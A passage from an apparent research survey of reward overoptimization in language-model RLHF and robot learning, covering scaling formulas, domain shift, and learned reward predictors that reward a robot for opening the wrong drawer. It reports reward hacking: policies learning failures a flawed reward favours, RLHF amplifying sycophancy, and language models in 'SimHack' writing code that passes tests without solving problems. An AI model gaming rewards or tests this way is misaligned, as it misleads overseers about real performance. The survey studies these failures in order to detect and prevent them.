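Finding where true reward starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, and asking people for that many judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model. For the optimization, they used PPO and best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

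Gold reward first rose and then fell. For PPO, it followed the formula

gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The initial policy has a gold reward of zero. For best-of-n, the formula is d(a − bd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to about 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

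The slope of the PPO curve is a − b − b ln d. It is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

Gold reward returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always e, or about 2.7, times as far out as the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is near d = 4.5 and the return to zero near d = 12.2:

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
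| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Gold reward is within 7 per cent of its peak anywhere between d = 3 and d = 6, so stopping a little early or late makes little difference to it. Finding this region is harder, because the predicted reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d even past the peak, and the peak's position is very sensitive to b. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 2.7.

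Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so true reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less, and true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. KL divergence is not comparable between methods, however, because PPO reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward.

The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the chosen answer was a sponge, with a predicted reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a rambling description of a tornado, with a predicted reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model's scores are evidently imperfect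 too, and the experiment does not measure how far they differ from what people want.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the predicted reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Fresh labels should help more. If the policy covers its total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay the same, the predicted gold reward rises by b × d × ln k. In the example, four stages would add about 2.5 at d = 4.5, more than the original peak. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula and did not test it. A frozen predictor in a target domain without labels cannot provide it.

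### How much preference data allows

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons that trained the reward model. More data helped, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

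The fact about maxima used in the table of prediction errors also applies to true rewards. If these are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is better than average by about σ√(2 ln n). Always choosing the best of n requires a KL divergence of about ln n, so a KL budget of K allows a choice among about e^K answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K is much larger than ln M, more divergence brings no further gain, and with an imperfect reward model it can do harm.

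The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6. This roughly doubles the budget but raises the limit on the gain by only about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and a curve in √M explained 80.3 per cent. With the larger reward models and noise-free labels, √ln M fitted significantly better than ln M. These results are strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but the exact form is less certain.

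Each increase in M came from adding questions, with 300 comparisons per question, so the smallest data set covered two questions and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of questions rather than the number of labels. If so, that would matter a good deal for transfer to a new domain.

The full version of the rule replaces M with pM, where p is the probability that an answer in the data is relevant to the current question. With 300,000 comparisons, if a new domain reduced p from 1 to 0.01, the logarithm would fall from 12.6 to 8.0 and the limit on the gain would fall by about 20 per cent. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because real domain shift also makes the predictor wrong about relevant answers.

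Aouad and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n and a second method that reweights a fixed set of answers, both of which select from what the initial policy already produces. Their results revise the position and height of the peak, but the PPO formula for what happens beyond it is still based on the 2022 experiments.

### When the predictor is already wrong at the start

In both studies, the reward models were trained on the initial policy's answers to questions of the same general kind as the test questions, so they were most accurate at d = 0. But after a change of domain, the predictor receives unfamiliar inputs even before fine-tuning begins. In Tang and colleagues' bound, the factor for the change in questions is already above 1 at that point, and it multiplies the contribution from the policy's own movement.

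A formula from Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, shows what this could do to the start of the curve. If training reweights the policy's candidate plans by their exponentiated predicted return, then for small d the true return changes by about

√2 × ρ × σ × d

Here σ is the standard deviation of true return among the initial policy's own candidates, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and true return among them. If predicted return is an increasing linear function of true return, ρ is still 1, so the harmless kind of domain shift leaves the initial slope unchanged. Scatter around that line reduces ρ and flattens the curve. If ρ is negative, true return falls from the first step, so there is no peak at which to stop training.

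Bakshi and Bose found that stronger search against a learned reward model can lower the true return in simulated robots. At each step, their planner makes 256 variations of a plan from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, scores them with a reward model learned from preference labels, and executes a weighted average. Stronger search puts more weight on the plans with the highest scores. On two walking tasks, the true return rose and then fell, peaking at about d = 1.2 and d = 1.0. On the drawer-opening and plate-sliding tasks, it fell from the start when the reward model was trained on 500 labels. On a window-opening task, it rose throughout.

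The usual check on a reward model, testing it against labelled data, was a poor guide to its ρ on the planner's candidates. The drawer model agreed with 88 per cent of held-out labels, but its ρ was only 0.07. One of the walking models had a per-step correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data, but its ρ was 0.66. More labels helped on the drawer, where the initial slope became positive at about 1,200 labels, but even 2,000 were not enough on plate-slide.

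These reward models were used in the same simulators that supplied their labelled data, not in a new domain. The low ρ on the drawer arose only because the planner's candidates differed from the labelled examples. The policy also stayed fixed, so the study shows the effect of selection but not of the rest of the feedback loop.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to a domain shift. It used a deliberately inaccurate simulator to score up to 75 short action sequences from a fixed robot policy. In some tests the simulator misplaced objects by about 10 cm in each direction, and in others the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error, choosing among 75 candidates still raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with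 49.8 per cent for an accurate simulator.

Some individual tasks, however, had worse results with more candidates. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the scoring simulator misplaced objects, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate reward of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In one group of tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. That difference is only six episodes out of 50, and Khattar and colleagues selected this group because it showed the effect. They also tested each kind of error at only one strength, so their results do not show how the best number of candidates changes as the shift grows.

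For language models, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) varies both the questions and the amount of search. The search builds solutions step by step and keeps the partial solutions that a learned verifier rates highest. The paper compares this with sampling the same number of complete solutions, and measures the share of problems with at least one correct solution. It creates a domain shift by leaving one difficulty level out of training. The table gives the advantage of search in percentage points, for a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer.

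| Test problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, included in training | +17.7 | −19.3 | −37.0 |
| Level 4, left out | +14.1 | −25.8 | −39.9 |
| Level 5, included in training | +7.0 | −23.9 | −30.9 |
| Level 5, left out | +1.2 | −32.8 | −34.0 |

Leaving a level out made the verifier less useful at both sample sizes. It increased the damage from additional search by only about 3 points, so the effects of the omission and the additional search were roughly additive here. With a verifier that judges each step, the corresponding change was 3 points smaller at level 4 and 4 points larger at level 5. The comparison is limited because the model that wrote the solutions had not seen the omitted level either, and no model was fine-tuned against the verifier.

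Studies that do train the policy have measured less. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how a family of reasoning models was trained, reports that questions unlike those in the reward model's data set often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers responded by using only questions from that data set. The paper does not give a performance curve.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives score curves for an 8-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO, with a cheap language model as the judge and a stronger one as the gold standard. The model trained on medical questions, and every 20 steps both judges scored its answers to a separate medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell from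 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. In both experiments, the policy trained on in-domain questions throughout, and only the test questions were out of domain.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, moved reward models between languages and between kinds of text, but they studied this transfer separately from the shift that PPO causes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, says the question of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned verifier is largely undeveloped.

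No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned policies at several levels of domain shift and tracked the true reward past its peak at each level. The closest is still the 2024 test by Wang and colleagues, which used several intensities of visual distraction but ended too early to show whether the true reward starts to decline sooner under a stronger shift. Continuing the same runs for longer in a simulator that records the true reward in the target domain would be enough to find out.

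## Failures that grow while success also grows, and a test before training

Overoptimization eventually lowers true reward, so anyone who can measure true reward will notice it. A problem is harder to notice when fine-tuning makes a robot succeed more often but also makes one particular mistake more common. *CriticHack*, a study by Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues, found this in a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.

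### The drawer experiment

The cabinet's upper drawer starts about half open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The remaining attempts are "other failures", in which neither drawer moved far enough.

The robot runs a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by removing the noise in several steps. The policy was first trained on demonstrations, without a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it with PPO over 5,040 simulated attempts. The only reward came at the end of each attempt from Robometer, a frozen predictor trained on recordings of many robots and tasks. Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The simulator separately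 recorded how far each drawer moved, but Robometer never received those measurements.

For comparison, other policies started from the same point and trained on true completion, which is how far the middle drawer is open at the end, as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. The table shows the average change in percentage points over five training runs with each reward, with 95 per cent intervals. Each policy made 512 test attempts.

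| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 (6.9 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.4) |
| True completion | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−1.9 to 5.2) |

The initial policy succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14 per cent. After training on Robometer, it succeeded in about 27 per cent and opened the wrong drawer in about 25 per cent, so wrong-drawer attempts doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of all failures. An operator who tracked only the predicted reward and the success rate would have seen both improve.

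Every Robometer run raised wrong-drawer failures by at least 9 points, while no completion run raised them by more than about 4. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results. Heavier optimization does not explain the difference, because the Robometer and completion policies had moved about equally far from the initial policy, with KL divergences of 2.46 and 2.33 per decision, respectively.

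A second study started from a policy already trained on learned rewards. Further training with Robometer raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts, one before and one after this training, with the same random seed in each pair. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. The policy had become better at opening drawers in general, including the wrong one.

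### Other predictors make the same mistake

Robometer is not unusual in this respect. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot has to put an onion in a pot but puts an egg there instead. The correct score is 1 out of 5, but two versions of RoboReward, another general-purpose predictor, gave the attempt 4 and 5. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also found in *Robometer* that RoboReward often gave its highest score for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake during training. In their own test on a real robot, training on Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent, while training on RoboReward reached 55 per cent.

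On the drawer task, both predictors had the problem. Across three policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, success rose by an average of 5.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points.

Robometer's published training recipe did not help either. It subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds back part of that for predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a set of 4,464 recorded drawer attempts, this stopping rule would have ended 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of the successes. It would also have ended the wrong-drawer failures about 59 steps earlier on average, avoiding the remaining step penalties. Policies trained on the recipe's total reward had a success rate 5.7 points higher and a wrong-drawer failure rate 11.1 points higher.

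### Trials on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a physical Franka Research 3 robot arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on completion each made 40 attempts, and the initial policy made 120. The researchers randomized the order within each round.

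| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after Robometer training than after completion training, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points. The researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial. The three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 attempts each, and the three completion policies did so 3, 5 and 4 times. The gain in success from Robometer training was too small to distinguish from chance. The tendency to open the wrong drawer, learned in simulation, therefore carried over to the real robot more clearly than the improvement in success did.

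### Why an accuracy check misses the problem

A common way to test a reward predictor is to measure how well it separates successes from failures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

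On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was only 0.539. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

AUROC against all failures = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the fraction of failures that involve the wrong drawer. The initial policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures were of this kind, so λ is 0.17. The AUROC against other failures was 0.914, which gives

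0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In the second study, Robometer usually scored wrong-drawer failures above successes. Its AUROC was 0.813 against all failures but 0.372 against wrong-drawer failures, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts out of 20,992 were wrong-drawer failures.

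To test whether Robometer used the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, so the predictor did distinguish between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", the average score for attempts that had opened the top drawer fell from 0.62 to 0.60, when it should have risen, while the average for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75. The predictor evidently detected that a drawer was opening but did not identify which drawer the instruction meant.

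A larger comparison, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 predictors on 1,117 videos of real robots and found a similar weakness in others. General-purpose vision-language models often lowered their scores when a robot dropped an object, but seldom when it put the object in the wrong place. Robometer did comparatively well, and few failed attempts reached the median score of completed ones. A predictor can evidently do well on average over many tasks and still make a serious error on one of them.

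### How optimization reweights outcomes

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β explains why success and wrong-drawer failures can grow together. Each attempt's probability is proportional to its initial probability times e^(r/β), where r is now the predicted reward. Adding up all the attempts with the same outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of e^(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) for all attempts)

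When the penalty is heavy, β is large and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then becomes

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (mean score for that outcome − mean score for all attempts)/β]

Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean, so a failure can become more common even if it scores lower than a success. On the initial policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the mean of all attempts was only 0.32 because most attempts were other failures with low scores. Both outcomes were well above the overall mean, so both became more common.

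Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same rule for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher mean score than correcting ones. With only two kinds of answer, the change is approximately

p × (1 − p) × (difference in mean score)/β

where p is the initial probability of agreeing. If the difference is 0.2 and β is 1, a model that agrees half the time will agree about 5 points more often, but one that agrees 1 per cent of the time will do so only about 0.2 points more often. A rare failure can therefore have a high score and still grow slowly at first.

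### When success starts to fall

As the policy improves, low-scoring attempts become rarer and the mean score rises. An outcome keeps becoming more common only while its average score is above that mean. If a failure scores slightly higher than success, the mean will eventually rise above the average score for success, and successes will start to become rarer.

Suppose 20 per cent of attempts succeed and score 0.65, 15 per cent open the wrong drawer and score 0.70, and the remaining 65 per cent score 0.15. For simplicity, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. The reweighting formula then gives:

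| Penalty weight β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure | Mean predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 52% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 43% | 12% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 55% | 1% | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.70 |

Success more than doubles while there are failures other than wrong-drawer ones left to replace. Once those run out, wrong-drawer failures can grow only at the expense of success. The decline in success is ordinary overoptimization, but by the time it starts, wrong-drawer failures already make up almost half of all attempts.

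Success fell when Luo and colleagues restricted what the policy could learn. They froze the movement-generating network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences, each tending to produce a particular behaviour. The policy soon chose mostly the few sequences with the highest scores. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

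For that run, the reweighting formula gave a 13.5-point drop in success and a 73.5-point rise in wrong-drawer failures, close to the measured 12.5 and 71.9. The researchers made 20 training runs of this restricted kind, some on the drawer and some on a cube-stacking task. They tested each stacking run with two colours of the wrong cube, which gave 29 sets of results. In the 26 sets for which they could calculate the changes, the rank correlation between calculated and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The calculations set β to match the rise in predicted reward that training had already produced, so they were not forecasts. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 sets.

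The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It is less precise when the whole movement-generating network can change, because training then produces behaviour that the initial policy never showed. For eight runs trained on Robometer, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. For training on a separate success classifier, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual rise.

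A failure's average score can also be a poor guide to whether strong optimization will make it more common. Suppose 95 per cent of one type of failure scores 0.3 and the other 5 per cent scores 1, while every other attempt scores 0.4. The failure's mean score is 0.335, so weak optimization makes it rarer. Under stronger optimization, with β = 0.1, its average weight e^(r/β) is about 1,120, against 55 for the other attempts, so it becomes more common. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high scores can cause the same reversal in language models.

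### Checking before training starts

The rule for weak optimization uses only the initial policy's attempts, so it can give a warning before any fine-tuning. The check has four steps:

1. Name the failure to watch for, such as opening the wrong drawer.
2. Run the initial policy and label each attempt by its outcome.
3. Score the same attempts with the frozen predictor.
4. Compare the failure's mean score with the mean of the attempts it competes with, which in the simplest case are all the attempts. If the failure scores higher, expect training to make it more common.

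Luo and colleagues report the check for nine studies, and made the prediction before training in seven of them. The next table gives four examples from the drawer task. Its scores are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Training reward | Mean score of wrong-drawer failures | Mean score of all attempts | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, policy from demonstrations | 0.61 | 0.32 | +10.9 |
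| Robometer, previously optimized policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | +3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | +11.1 |
| Success classifier, previously optimized policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | −1.2 |

The failure grew in every case where it scored above the mean and in none where it scored below. The success classifier in the last row was trained on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator. Training the policy with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points, and multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no further improvement.

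The check also revealed a problem on real images. In the physical arm's 120 trials with the initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts. Training the policy on the real arm with this reward would probably have taught it the same habit.

### The stacking test

The strongest test used a different task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took a cube from one starting position than from the other. With these two colours, the position affected the score more than whether it was the right cube.

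Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase when the wrong cube was in the favoured position. These stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts over three training runs. Training on true success with the same arrangement eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, putting the right one in the favoured position, they predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero.

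The swapped arrangement also shows why the comparison group matters. Stacks of the wrong cube had a mean score of 0.52, far above the 0.16 for attempts that stacked nothing. That put them above the mean of all attempts, so by that comparison they should have become more common. But stacks of the right cube scored even higher, so as attempts that stacked nothing became rarer, the overall mean would rise past 0.52 and stacks of the wrong cube would become less common.

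A third arrangement put the correct cube in the less favoured position and used a blue decoy in half of the attempts and a near-red decoy in the other half. The reweighting formula, applied to each colour separately, predicted that the policy would choose the near-red decoy more often relative to the correct cube. Luo and colleagues expected the opposite, because the initial policy mostly chose by position, not colour, and Robometer scored the red cube clearly higher than the blue one. Training eliminated wrong-object stacks with both decoy colours. Predicting this result therefore required some knowledge of how the policy made its choices, as well as the scores.

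### What the check needs

The test requires someone to think of the failure beforehand and label one batch of attempts, and the failure has to occur in that batch. If the initial policy makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in 100 attempts. If it does appear, a few examples may be enough to show a large difference in score. Only ten of the 120 real-arm trials were wrong-drawer failures, but their mean score was 0.50 above the overall mean, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.7.

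Like any test on the initial policy's attempts, the check misses failures that appear only during fine-tuning, so it is less useful for long training runs than for short ones that stay near the initial policy.

The check also doesn't show how soon a failure will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models that learned to write programs that passed the automatic tests without solving the problem. They recorded when a model first cheated this way in at least half of its attempts. A model that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The same initial model could also reach it much sooner or later depending on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate.

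Deng and colleagues instead fitted a small simulation of the training process to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulation's predictions of the median time to reach the halfway point were off by 11 per cent on average for eight new training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model. This method requires several complete training runs and a reliable way to detect the cheating, so it is much more work than labelling one batch.

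### Scoring a corrected image

If the check predicts trouble, the obvious remedy is to train on outcome labels, as with the success classifier. Luo and colleagues also corrected Robometer's reward without labels or retraining. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames and moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position. They left the robot and the named object as they were, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer.

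If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the corrected images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed. Robometer's mean score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted that these failures would not increase.

In three training runs on the corrected score, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.9 points, which is within the noise. Training on true completion gave practically the same results. In the stacking arrangement that had produced 69 per cent wrong-object stacks, policies trained on the corrected score produced none, and the number of correct stacks rose from 24 to between 102 and 106 out of 128. On the physical arm, the new drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of 120 trials, compared with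 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies, and their success rate was about the same.

Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The robot had moved another drawer by more than that in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

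The correction needs a simulator because it requires an image of something that did not happen, such as the same attempt with the upper drawer back in its original place. The method also needs a list of the objects that the instruction names, and it would give wrong scores for a task that requires moving an object the instruction leaves out. A simulator with this information can often compute true completion directly, as it did for the drawer, so the corrected score is most useful when there are many simulated tasks and nobody has written a success rule for each.

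## Reward predictors trained on many robots and tasks

A reward predictor trained on one robot in one simulator faces a large domain shift in almost any real kitchen. The shift would be smaller if the training data already included many kitchens, robots and instructions, so several groups have trained a single general predictor on large collections of robot videos, hoping that a new robot or task will resemble something in them. This improves coverage of the target domain. It helps less with policy-induced shift, because most recorded videos show a person or a good policy succeeding, while a policy in training fails in its own ways.

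### Pre-training a policy and a reward together

*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) describes RoboFuME, an early system of this kind. It prepares both the policy and the reward predictor before the robot starts to practise. The policy learns from demonstrations of the new task and from about 1,000 related recordings per task, collected at another institution. The predictor is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. It receives a camera image and a question such as "is green cabbage placed in the sink?", and the reward is 1 if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". To train it, Yang and colleagues labelled the last three frames of each demonstration "yes" and all earlier frames "no".

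The robot then practises almost unattended. It attempts the task until the predictor detects success or 150 steps have passed, then tries to undo the task, and starts again. After 30,000 steps, or two to four hours, average performance over five real tasks rose from 50 to 76 per cent. The robot improved most at putting a lid on a pot, going from success in 40 per cent of 20 trials to 95 per cent.

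RoboFuME still needs data from the target domain. For each task, people recorded 50 demonstrations, 50 examples of undoing the task and up to 20 failures. But the broad pre-training also mattered. In a simulated sorting task, the pre-trained vision-language model gave usable rewards, while a small network trained from scratch on the same labels gave rewards too poor for the policy to improve.

While the robot practised covering a cube with a cloth, the predictor missed 80.9 per cent of true successes and wrongly rewarded 6.3 per cent of failures. Yang and colleagues take the low false-positive rate as a sign that the policy had little to exploit. But successes were rare, and only 15.3 per cent of the rewards were for true successes. These figures imply that about 56 of every 1,000 observations showed a success, and that the predictor rewarded about 11 of them along with about 59 failures.

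Performance on this task nevertheless rose from 60 to 80 per cent. One likely reason is that a success still earned a reward three times as often as a failure. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the average predicted reward is 0.063 plus 0.128 times the true reward, a linear error that is mostly harmless. But if the false positives are concentrated in one easily reached state, the policy can learn to go there instead of completing the task. RoboFuME guards against this with a training term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues found that without this term, behaviour got worse during training.

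### Making failures out of successes

RoboFuME fine-tunes its predictor for each new task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained one that should work on new tasks without further training. It watches a whole attempt and gives a single score at the end:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the instruction |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
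| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements violated |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after comparing several kinds of learned reward on three simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained on five-level or continuous progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on a learned reward for success or failure alone did much worse. The five levels are also easier for people to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

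The main source of videos was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The demonstrations that Lee and colleagues took from it were all successes, so a predictor trained on them alone could give every attempt a 5 and always be right. They made failures from these videos in two ways:

- Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video earns only partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models describe each video, write the new instructions and reject inconsistent ones.
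- Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the task is finished.

They also added RoboArena, which contains real attempts by robot policies, including natural failures, that people scored for progress. The full training set had 45,072 examples.

Training on artificial failures greatly improved the measured accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the average error on the test set was 0.845 points with all the data, 1.075 without clipped videos and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. But most failures in the test set were produced by the same relabelling and clipping. On the RoboArena part, where failures were natural, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. The experiment therefore shows that the predictor learned to recognize artificial failures, but gives little evidence that training on them helps it recognize natural ones.

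The full test set has 2,831 episodes checked by people, with task descriptions that do not appear in the training data. Lee and colleagues used it to compare 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier apart from their own. The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialized for robots, had an average error of 0.906. Accuracy varied widely between robots, and the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model was off by an average of 1.394 points on videos of one two-armed robot. Its overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a particular new domain.

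### From accurate scores to better policies

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate predictor trains a better policy. They saved one predictor at different stages of its training and measured the error of each version, and of the original vision-language model, on held-out episodes. They then used each to train policies on the same three simulated tasks. The correlation between accuracy and final policy performance was 0.83.

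A correlation of 0.83 accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation, but this was a favourable test. The predictors differed mainly in how far their training had progressed, and a barely trained predictor is likely to be bad at everything. The training and test episodes also came from the same simulator in which the policies learned. The result does not show whether average accuracy is a good way to choose between two well-trained predictors with different weaknesses, or whether the correlation would hold in a new domain. In the drawer experiment, Robometer had good overall accuracy but made a serious error about one kind of failure.

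Lee and colleagues gave RoboReward a harder test on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a diffusion policy for 6,000 steps, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The robot had to move a toy monkey onto a towel or pull open a drawer, and they tested each policy in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
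| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

The improvement with RoboReward is far too large to be due to chance. RoboReward's shortfall against human judgement is less certain, because it is only five successes on the first task and two on the second. The standard errors of these differences are about 15 and 11 percentage points, so a larger test might show almost no gap or a considerably wider one. The domain was only partly new, because RoboReward's training data included thousands of examples with the same type of arm, though none with these scenes or tasks.

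### Learning from comparisons

The right score for a failed attempt is often unclear. If a robot lifts a cup, carries it most of the way to a shelf and drops it, one person might give it a 2 and another a 3, but both would agree that an attempt ending with the cup on the shelf was better. Liang and colleagues used such comparisons to train Robometer on more than a million recordings of robots, simulations and people, covering 21 kinds of robot.

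In training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. Both videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue. The pairs come from three sources:

- two attempts at the same task that ended differently, such as a success and a failure;
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them;
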